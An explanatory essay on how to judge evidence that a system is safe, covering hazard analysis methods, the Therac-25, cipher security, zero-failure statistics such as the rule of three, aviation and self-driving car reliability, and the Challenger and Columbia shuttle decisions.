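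System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is designed to deal with such cases. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that safety is a problem of control, and that accidents can happen even when every component works correctly. The analyst lists the commands that people and machines give, such as "stop the pump", and asks when each would be unsafe. A command can be missing, come when it shouldn't, come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time. For the petrol tank, this might reveal that the operators at each end of the pipeline expect each other to stop the pump. An FMEA would probably miss this because no component has failed.

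### How much the methods miss

*Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) reviews about 30 years of attempts to improve methods such as HAZOP and FMEA. It concludes that these methods "do not guarantee completeness" and that identifying hazards is the weakest link in risk assessment. It also lists the quality of human imagination as a difficulty, although the methods were supposed to make imagination less important.

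The guide words produce a nearly complete list of deviations, but not necessarily a complete list of hazards. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues write in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that a team can consider the right deviation and still fail to recognise one of its causes or consequences. The same scenario often comes up under more than one guide word, which gives the team a second chance to spot it but also makes the meetings tedious. Pasman and Rogers note that teams tire so quickly that they are advised to meet for only half of each day.

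The share of hazards a team misses is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list to compare with its findings. The available figures come from accidents. *Data-Based Semi-Automatic Hazard Identification for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios* (Park, 2017) describes Kaszniak's 2010 count from 46 US Chemical Safety Board reports on serious chemical accidents. Twenty-one of the accidents were directly connected with hazard analysis. Nine of those plants had done no analysis, eight had ignored lessons from past incidents in theirs, and four had left out a credible scenario.

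Analysts may miss far fewer than 12 hazards out of 21, because plants where the analysis found every serious hazard, and the owners dealt with them, rarely appear in accident reports. Even if analysts caught 99% of hazards, most accidents at the plants they had examined might come from the other 1%. Teams could probably improve their analyses easily, without imagining anything new, by looking up past experience, which they overlooked in eight of the 12 failed analyses.

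Researchers could estimate a miss rate properly by having two teams analyse the same plant separately and comparing their lists, or by hiding known faults in a design and counting how many a team finds. Computers can help with the tedium, but when McCoy and colleagues tested a program for automating HAZOP around 2000, only about 10–30% of the scenarios it produced were correct and useful. Other developers have claimed much better results. Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers who were there when HAZOP began, also warned that a program reading a drawing would miss dangers that somebody on the team knows about but the drawing doesn't show.

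Cameron and colleagues argue that only an approach covering the whole system can provide completeness for plant, people and procedures. Such an approach is plausibly necessary, but that doesn't make it sufficient. Analysts who use STPA still have to work out why a command might go wrong, and they can't check that they have thought of every reason.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, shows the danger of an incomplete list of hazards. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died.

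The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment, and it would hit the patient directly if it came on without the target in place. Earlier models had physical devices to prevent this, but the manufacturer, AECL, relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25.

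AECL carried out a safety analysis in 1983 using fault trees. The analysts assumed that testing had removed most programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. Investigators later traced overdoses to errors in the software.

AECL's engineers repeatedly concluded that the machine couldn't have caused an injury because they could find no way it could. After the first accident, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and the engineers said it could not. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later reported that a patient had strange burns, AECL answered that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused them, and gave technical reasons. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries,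 although it had already investigated a suspected overdose in Ontario.

In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose from a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which displayed "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers tested the machine, could not reproduce the fault, and said an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into use, and in April it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will. It occurred when somebody typed the code for X-rays, corrected it to electrons, and finished within about eight seconds. The operator could do this easily because she had entered so many prescriptions, but the engineers typed more slowly, so their tests had almost no chance of finding the fault.

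By then AECL also had direct evidence of harm, since patients had been burned. An engineer's failure to think of a mechanism should count for very little against injuries that are hard to explain any other way.

Engineers could have prevented these overdoses without first finding the software errors. They only had to see that the strong beam must never come on unless the target is in place, and fit a switch that physically enforced this. The older Therac-20 contained the same programming error that caused the Tyler accidents, but its protective circuits shut the machine down before it could harm anyone.

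### Ciphers that nobody has broken

Cryptographers openly rely on a failure to find dangers as evidence of safety. For most of the ciphers that protect bank transfers and private messages, nobody has proved that an efficient attack is impossible. People trust these ciphers because capable attackers have tried to break them for years and failed.

Bruce Schneier, who wrote the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, argues that a designer's failure to break their own cipher is little evidence that it is secure. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* quotes his remark that anyone, from a hopeless beginner to a leading expert, can design a cipher that they can't break themselves. The hard part is designing one that no one else can break, even after years of analysis. The same page quotes Phil Zimmermann, who devised a scheme as a college student in the early 1970s, before he invented the encryption program PGP.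 He thought the scheme would defeat even government intelligence agencies. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework assignment for students to break.

Designers are poor judges of their own ciphers, partly because they check them with the same misunderstandings they had when designing them. They may also be reluctant to look hard for flaws in their own work. Arbital describes a programmer who imagines an attacker seeing random-looking data and giving up. Outside experts bring different knowledge, and many would be delighted to find a flaw. They can still have a blind spot in common, but it is less likely to be the designer's.

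Schneier also asks people who vouch for a system to show what they have broken, for the same reason that an electrician tries a voltage tester on a live wire. A cryptographer who has broken twenty ciphers has shown an ability to find flaws, so failing to break another is evidence that the cipher is secure. A designer who has never broken anything has not shown that ability, so their failure to find a flaw is weak evidence.

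Schneier calls the habit behind this advice the security mindset. Good engineering, he writes, "involves thinking about how things can be made to work", while the security mindset involves thinking about how to make them fail. Cryptographers need this mindset more than bridge builders do, partly because intelligent attackers try to break ciphers. Most new ciphers also turn out to be insecure, whereas competent engineers usually design sound bridges. A search that finds no flaws therefore leaves more doubt about a new cipher than the same search would leave about a bridge.

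### Two trusted assumptions that were false

An AI-generated proof in October 2026 showed that even decades of expert search can miss something. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that many results in theoretical computer science depended on. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Researchers had found small speedups for both but had never lowered either exponent, so they hypothesized that nobody could. The proof lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

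The experts had reasons for their confidence. Both problems reduce to a third one about triangles in networks, so a fast method for the triangle problem would also solve the other two quickly. Researchers therefore regarded the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, and "the evidence seemed good". The 2026 programme of the FOCS conference included a paper called *3SUM Is Really Hard*. But the links that made each assumption seem well supported also meant that one discovery could refute them all, and a new algorithm for a version of the triangle problem refuted both hypotheses and several others.

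The experts had also come close to the answer. The algorithm adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other mathematical identities, without success. Researchers had thought that this type of method was useful only for a different kind of input. When searchers share a belief like this, having many of them is little better than having a few.

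Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm without any human input during the session. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the hardness of a related problem, and it instead found a faster way to solve the problem. Anthropic later used a model to check the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line. By 14 October, Karingula and Lovett had used help from AI agents to produce a simpler version with weaker exponents, in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026). Specialists had missed the idea for decades, even though it was not especially hard to follow once it had been found.

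The refutation showed that the experts were wrong to think the exponent could not be lowered, but a system that only needed 3SUM to take roughly *n*² steps would still be secure. For a list of a million numbers, *n* to the power 1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*², and the algorithm has so much fixed overhead that it may be useless in practice. A search can miss small exceptions to a sweeping claim and still be good at finding dangers large enough to matter.

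Researchers also had some warning, because they already knew that both problems become much easier in certain idealised models of computing, which count only some of the steps. They know of no such shortcut for CNF-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of logical conditions. The hypothesis that CNF-SAT is hard still stands, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams suspect that refuting it would require other techniques. Assumptions that have withstood equally long searches can therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

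### What the surviving standards show

The 3SUM and APSP results do not give a detection rate for expert search, because failed attacks on an assumption are publicized less often than successful ones. Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on 30 November 2026, are more informative because they include failures as well as a success. Lattice systems are a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers, and two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with a special algebraic structure.

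An unreleased Claude model found a new quantum attack on some problems of this structured kind. Anthropic said there is no real-world risk to today's security, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). A group of outside cryptographers broadly agreed. Against the US standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack is important in theory because, if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

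So the experts had missed a real weakness, though not one that breaks the standards. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. For now, the standards remain unbroken, which is evidence that they are secure, but weaker evidence than if the model had found nothing.

The evidence of security is better for lattices without the special structure. Anthropic said it found no improved attack on the mainstream systems that use them, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG considers this "meaningful evidence" that they are secure against quantum computers. The model had just found a weakness that human experts had missed, so it passes Schneier's test of showing what it has broken. The strength of the evidence still depends on how much effort went into the search, and on whether an attack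 on unstructured lattices would require a kind of idea that the model is bad at finding.

CIRG recommends that organisations continue to adopt the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advises them to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. An attacker has to break every scheme in a well-designed combination, so the organisation doesn't need to know in advance which one has a flaw.

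## What a record without failures shows

Ciphers are unusual because experts spend years trying to break them. Defenders of most other systems point instead to years of use without a failure. Such a record can be better evidence than a failed attempt to imagine a danger, because a system in use can fail in ways nobody thought of. The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances the system has had to fail and how rare failure needs to be.

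### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon performs an operation *n* times without a serious complication. If every operation carries the same risk *p*, and one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would give it only a 5% chance:

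(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean operations, the upper 95% confidence bound on the risk is about 1%. This means that if the risk were above 1%, a record this clean would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the risk is below 1%, because that probability also depends on how likely a high risk was to begin with.

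Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

The rule of three's bound is a worst case, and using it as an estimate can mislead people. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe what happened when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results and no positive ones. Using the bound as the false-positive rate put Casey's chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Using the best estimate Smith and a colleague could make from medical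 advice and the test's record put it at 5.3%. Assuming the worst about the test therefore made Casey's risk look far too low.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation requires some critical aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show this with 95% confidence. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine running continuously, or 34 years on 10,000 machines. The target is still sensible. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that if a system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

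Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, looked for a quicker way and found none. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, they first considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. This fails because the most frequent bugs appear first, leaving ones that rarely appear. In one experimental program, fixing six bugs cut the failure rate to less than one in 1,000 inputs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would have to wait hundreds of thousands of years for the last of those bugs to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

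The other idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, two will almost never fail together. But programmers find the same things difficult. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, testing can't rule out this kind of shared failure. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, which is about 1,000 times more often than if they were independent. Someone who tested them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure.

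Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to work out how long a system is likely to keep running. For an observer who knows nothing except that it has run for *t₀* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without one, a 50% chance of running another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. A long run without failures therefore supports only a 50% chance of another equally long one.

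The formula assumes an observer who has no other evidence about the system, but anyone who has built a system has some. That evidence changes the formula, but it must then supply nearly all of the confidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a team that tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants even odds of a million more must essentially have believed before the test that the system would run that long.

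Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini's look back at their earlier paper, points out that the main doubts are then whether engineers can trust the simulator and whether their checking software would recognise a wrong answer.

None of this shows that aircraft software is dangerous. Regulators approve it mainly because its developers followed strict practices, and Bloomfield and Rushby say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that left out a hazard. Before the fatal crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, for instance, engineers had not dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor. The industry's methods for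 checking that systems meet their requirements have worked well, but nobody could have shown by testing alone that they would.

### What driving data have shown

The same problem applies to self-driving cars, though the target is easier. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again. To show that they were 20% safer than human drivers, allowing for some deaths, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles. That would take 100 cars about 500 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when the report came out.

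Google's project later became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out to about 3 such crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be luck. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone.

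The answer came long before 11 billion miles because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and because the improvement was much bigger than 20%. But the comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it provides little evidence about deaths alone. It also leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get hardly any snow.

Kalra and Paddock were right about the problem they posed, how to prove the cars safe before letting the public use them. Waymo drove most of these miles after it began carrying passengers. It uses a safety case, rather than the crash record, to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, and treats the crash record as a later check. Strigini, quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that developers need to wait a long time if accident-free driving is their only evidence.

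### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Many systems have a record of small failures that their owners understand, but the next failure could be of a new type. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this kind of problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial shows a new type of failure is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials.

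Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 trips. On 900 of them nothing goes wrong, on 70 a wheel sticks, and on 18 the robot drops a box. Each of the other 12 trips goes wrong in a way that happens only once. The estimated chance that the next trip goes wrong in a new way is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

This works because each trip in the record can be treated as a new trip and compared with the other 999. A trip with a stuck wheel would not surprise somebody who had seen the others, because 69 of them also had a stuck wheel. Only the 12 one-off failures would be surprising. So 1.2% of the trips were unlike any other in the record, and the next trip has about a 1.2% chance of producing a new kind of failure. If the robot makes 500 trips a day, its owner should expect several new kinds of failure tomorrow. The estimate does not show how bad they will be.

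Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. If the tool finds no crashes, counting types of crash gives an unhelpful estimate of zero. Böhme instead counts the different ways inputs exercise the program, such as which parts of the code they reach, and treats each way as a species that a biologist might collect. If the first crash would come from a new species, the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of a crash. The limit fails if a bug is in code that the tool has already reached. It can also fail if the tool changes its inputs in response to what it finds, because the next input is then unlike the earlier ones.

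### What a clean record assumes

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the trials, that the trials are independent, and that somebody would notice a failure.

Conditions change when a system moves to a new place, gains new users, or ages, and when engineers modify it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, so after a repair, the earlier record counts only as far as engineers are confident that they introduced no new fault. An attacker changes the conditions deliberately by looking for inputs that ordinary users never tried.

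Trials that share a cause of failure are not independent. If 1,000 houses stand on a flood plain where one flood would reach them all, ten dry years give an insurer only ten trials. Those ten years are compatible with a yearly flood risk as high as 26%. An insurer who counted them as 10,000 independent house-years might put the risk below 3 in 10,000.

If people notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the rate of noticed failures, so the bound on the true rate is 3/(*d* × *n*). A surgeon who hears about only a quarter of complications needs four times as many operations with no reported complications to support the same claim as a surgeon who hears about all of them.

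People also choose which records to mention. If 100 surgeons each perform 20 operations, and each operation has a 5% risk of a complication, about 36 of the surgeons will have no complications. Those 36 may sincerely advertise their perfect records, although they are no better than the others.

### Near misses

A record still counts as clean if it includes near misses, and people sometimes even read them as proof of a safety margin. Suppose trains on a busy line run past a red signal ten times in 10,000 journeys, and each stops before hitting anything. Ten overruns without a collision are compatible with a 26% chance of a collision at each one, by the same reasoning as for the ten dry years, so a manager couldn't conclude from them that the line can cope with overruns.

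Whether the overruns should reassure the manager depends on what the engineers expected. If they designed the line with 180 metres of clear track beyond the signal, and every train stopped within 20 metres, the distances are good evidence that the margin is adequate. If they assumed that trains would never pass the signal, the overruns show that they misunderstood the line, and nobody designed whatever prevented a collision. Near misses of this second kind reassured NASA's managers, who kept flying shuttles despite eroded O-ring seals and, later, foam strikes.

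### Getting more from a short record

Knowledge of the design can make a short record much more informative. Winkler and colleagues discuss an imaginary new contrast agent for X-ray scans. An older agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, 12 times the old one's. But suppose doctors expected the two agents to be similar, and were 95% sure that the new one was at most five times as risky. Combining this belief with the data from the 167 patients lowers the upper bound on its risk to 0.11%.

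A lot depends on how the analyst turns such beliefs into a curve. The curve in this example fits both of the doctors' beliefs, but it also implies roughly a two-in-three chance that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, which few doctors would accept if asked. The same difficulty arises when the analyst claims to know nothing. Statisticians have several standard ways of representing ignorance, and Winkler and colleagues show that these methods give very different answers when there have been no failures.

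Conservative Bayesian methods deal with this by using only one or two beliefs about the system and assuming the worst about everything else. Suppose engineers need an emergency shutdown system to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and their knowledge of the design makes them 90% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000. The worst case is that it fails exactly once in 10,000 if they are right and just over once in 1,000 if they are wrong. The probability that it passes 1,000 tests in a row is then 90% if they are right and 37% if they are wrong. Passing them all therefore raises the engineers' confidence from 90% to about 96%, and passing 3,000 raises it to 99%. The result is only as reliable as the original 90%, which needs evidence of its own.

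Designers can also avoid depending on a very low failure rate. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from a separate system.

Staged exposure means using a system first where a failure would do little harm, and expanding only while the record stays clean. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for self-driving cars, along with rules that regulators would revise as they learned more. The stages need to grow slowly. Suppose an operator knows only that a system has a clean record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if each stage doubles the total running time, the chance of a failure in each stage is 50%. If each stage adds only a tenth to the total, the chance is 9%.

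Slow growth helps only if people can survive the early failures and learn from them. It also gives little warning of dangers that appear only at scale, such as a fault that makes every car in a city stop at once, or a harmful response that a language model gives in one conversation in ten million.

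## When engineers were asked to prove the danger: Challenger and Columbia

The United States lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and seven astronauts died each time. Before each loss, engineers had raised concerns with managers but couldn't prove the danger, and the managers treated the lack of proof as a reason to carry on.

### The joint and the forecast

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments, and two rubber-like rings called O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure inside the rocket opened the joint slightly, and the rings had to spring out and fill the gap within a fraction of a second. If the first ring was too slow, gas would leak past it, leaving only the second ring to hold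 the gas back.

Cold makes the rings stiff. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at about 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985. On that launch, gas had leaked past the first ring in a joint on each booster and turned the grease behind it black. Forecasters now expected the air to be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch.

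### The teleconference

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the decision from participants' testimony. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA managers, including those at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching unless the rings were at 53°F or warmer. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back.

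Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, rejected the reasoning. He said NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, had flown successfully 24 times without one, and might have to wait until April to launch if it adopted the proposed one. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

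Mulloy had reason to question the 53°F limit. It was only the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight, and no test had shown that the rings began to fail there. But doubts about that limit were not evidence that the rings would work at 26°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, could see why NASA questioned 53°F but not why it would accept anything below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a huge mass of propellant would barely cool in a few hours, however cold the air was.

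Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason and two other managers decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol came back on the line to say so.

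The managers had some evidence for their view. In tests, rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them, and a ring had sealed twice at 30°F, though in a laboratory device rather than a real joint. The senior officials who gave the final approval for the launch never heard about the dispute.

### Proving that a seal would fail

Boisjoly told the Commission that the best summary of the meeting came from a colleague, who said the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Before other flights, they had needed to show that the shuttle was ready. Lund described the same reversal, testifying that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He said he had recognised the reversal only several days later.

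The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have given such a proof. He asked Boisjoly whether the engineers had been looking for proof that the seal would fail. When Boisjoly said yes, Feynman replied that if they had proved that all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because the seals held in five of the boosters' six joints.

At most, an engineer could have shown that a failure was too likely. If each of the six joints had a 98% chance of holding in the cold, independently of the others, an engineer would expect any particular joint to hold, but the chance of at least one failing would be about 11%.

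The engineers' failure to prove the danger was therefore almost no evidence of safety. They had a few hours and no test of a complete joint at the forecast temperature, so they would probably have failed whether or not the joint was about to leak. Suppose the soot from 1985 justified estimating a 10% chance of disaster, and the engineers had a 5% chance of proving the danger that evening if it was real. Their failure should have lowered the estimate only to about 9.5%.

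A similar dispute arose the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, had never seen a launch in such conditions and could not predict where the ice would go. John Peller, a Rockwell vice president, told NASA that serious damage was unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen. NASA's engineers had calculated that ice falling from the launch tower would miss the orbiter, so NASA went ahead with the launch.

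The Commission found this decision questionable, because NASA again seemed to want a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. It also found that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous and that the ice did not cause the accident. NASA can put the burden of proof on the wrong side without causing an accident, which makes the habit harder to notice.

### The photographs that NASA didn't take

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers who found the strike on film the next day had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Engineers and their managers made three separate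 requests for images.

On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for the photographs. They said they didn't, and NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had not asked the engineers analysing the strike. The engineers believed management had turned them down, although the decision was not meant as a direct reply to them.

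The engineers then discussed whether they had a "mandatory need" for the photographs, a term most of them couldn't define. They needed photographs to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before they could get any. The Board found that managers had required the engineers to prove that the strike made the shuttle unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that the shuttle was safe.

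Without photographs, the engineers had to rely on a formula called Crater, which earlier engineers had checked against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in tests and didn't allow for the tiles' tougher lower layer.

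A similar formula applied to the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam struck at 21 degrees. The engineers also discounted this result, because the formula was based on ice, which is denser than foam. Some were uncomfortable about this, but nobody did another analysis of the panels.

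On 24 January the engineers reported that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight, and they stressed how uncertain it was. Ham's team heard a short spoken summary that mentioned the uncertainty, but according to the Board nobody asked a technical question about it. The minutes of the meeting left out the foam strike.

Ham had also said that there wasn't much anyone could do about damage during the flight, which would have made the photographs of little use to the crew. Her team had ruled out a rescue without studying it. When the Board later asked NASA to study the question, NASA concluded that it might have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February. Columbia's crew could have stayed in orbit until the 15th. The rescue would have been difficult, and NASA would have needed to know about the damage within the first week.

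The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air came through a breach in the front edge of the left wing and melted the structure inside. That July, investigators fired foam at a replica of the wing, and it made a hole about 16 inches across in one of the carbon panels. Shuttle managers had believed that foam couldn't seriously damage these panels.

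### How damage became reassuring

The shuttle's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. Columbia's first flight, in 1981, broke those rules, and workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Later shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents. The Board found that as flight after flight landed safely, NASA's engineers and managers increasingly treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

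In October 2002, foam broke off a shuttle's tank and struck one of the boosters. The foam that later hit Columbia came from the same part of the tank. At NASA's review before the next flight, a slide listed reasons for going ahead. One was that foam had not dangerously damaged a shuttle in 112 flights, including three known to have lost foam from that part of the tank. Three harmless losses are compatible with a chance of dangerous damage as high as 63% each time. Ham attended the review and did not question the argument. She reread it while Columbia was in orbit and wrote to her boss that it "was lousy then and still is", but she was mainly concerned with whether it would justify the next launch.

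In 1988, debris knocked a tile off Atlantis during a flight. Its commander later said that hot gas might have burned through the skin if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be at that spot. NASA traced the debris to a booster and changed the material, but it should also have treated the incident as a warning about debris in general.

The O-rings have a similar history. In 1985, after the primary O-ring in one joint failed, NASA restricted further launches, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Marshall's managers believed that the rings could erode somewhat and still seal with a wide margin. They did not record the erosion as an anomaly, so reports to more senior managers gave little sign of a problem.

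The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in a 1996 book about Challenger, called this process the normalisation of deviance. An organisation sees something that the design doesn't allow, finds a reason to tolerate it, and then compares the next incident with the last one instead of with the design. Vaughan argues that NASA's managers followed official procedures at each step and were not knowingly breaking rules to meet a schedule. At the teleconference they asked for numbers, as NASA's engineering culture required.

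Some of Boisjoly's own testimony supports Vaughan's account. One of the charts he showed that night came unchanged from an earlier presentation, and it set out the reasons for continuing to fly as well as his main concerns. The Commission put more weight on commercial pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

These explanations are compatible, but Vaughan's doesn't explain why Boisjoly and Lund both found the meeting so unusual. Marshall normally made launches safer by demanding rigorous evidence from contractors who said they were ready to fly, but that evening it demanded the same rigour from a contractor who wanted to wait. An organisation can therefore apply its usual standard of proof and still make a dangerous decision, if it asks for proof of danger instead of proof of safety.

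### How good the engineers' evidence was

The engineers' case had a weakness. During the teleconference, somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring in October 1985, when the rings were at 75°F. If the joint leaked in warm weather too, temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more and blacker soot, but he was comparing only two flights.

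The leak at 75°F weakened the argument for a limit of 53°F, but it was also evidence that the joint was unreliable in any weather. In a bench test by Thompson, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But the joints had held when Thiokol fired whole motors on the ground with the rings at just under 50°F. Someone could reasonably conclude that nobody understood the joint, and that it therefore should not be tried at a much lower temperature.

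Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blames the engineers for not making a better case. They sent 13 charts, and none of them plotted damage against temperature for every flight, including the flights with no damage. Figures that investigators compiled after the accident show that the rings had some damage on every launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 warmer ones. Tufte argues that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a good graph of these figures.

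Boisjoly and others who defend the engineers reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn the graph, because they knew the ring temperatures for only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985 but had not received them. The defenders also object that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures and counts every kind of damage, when the engineers were worried about one kind, gas leaking past a ring that had not sealed.

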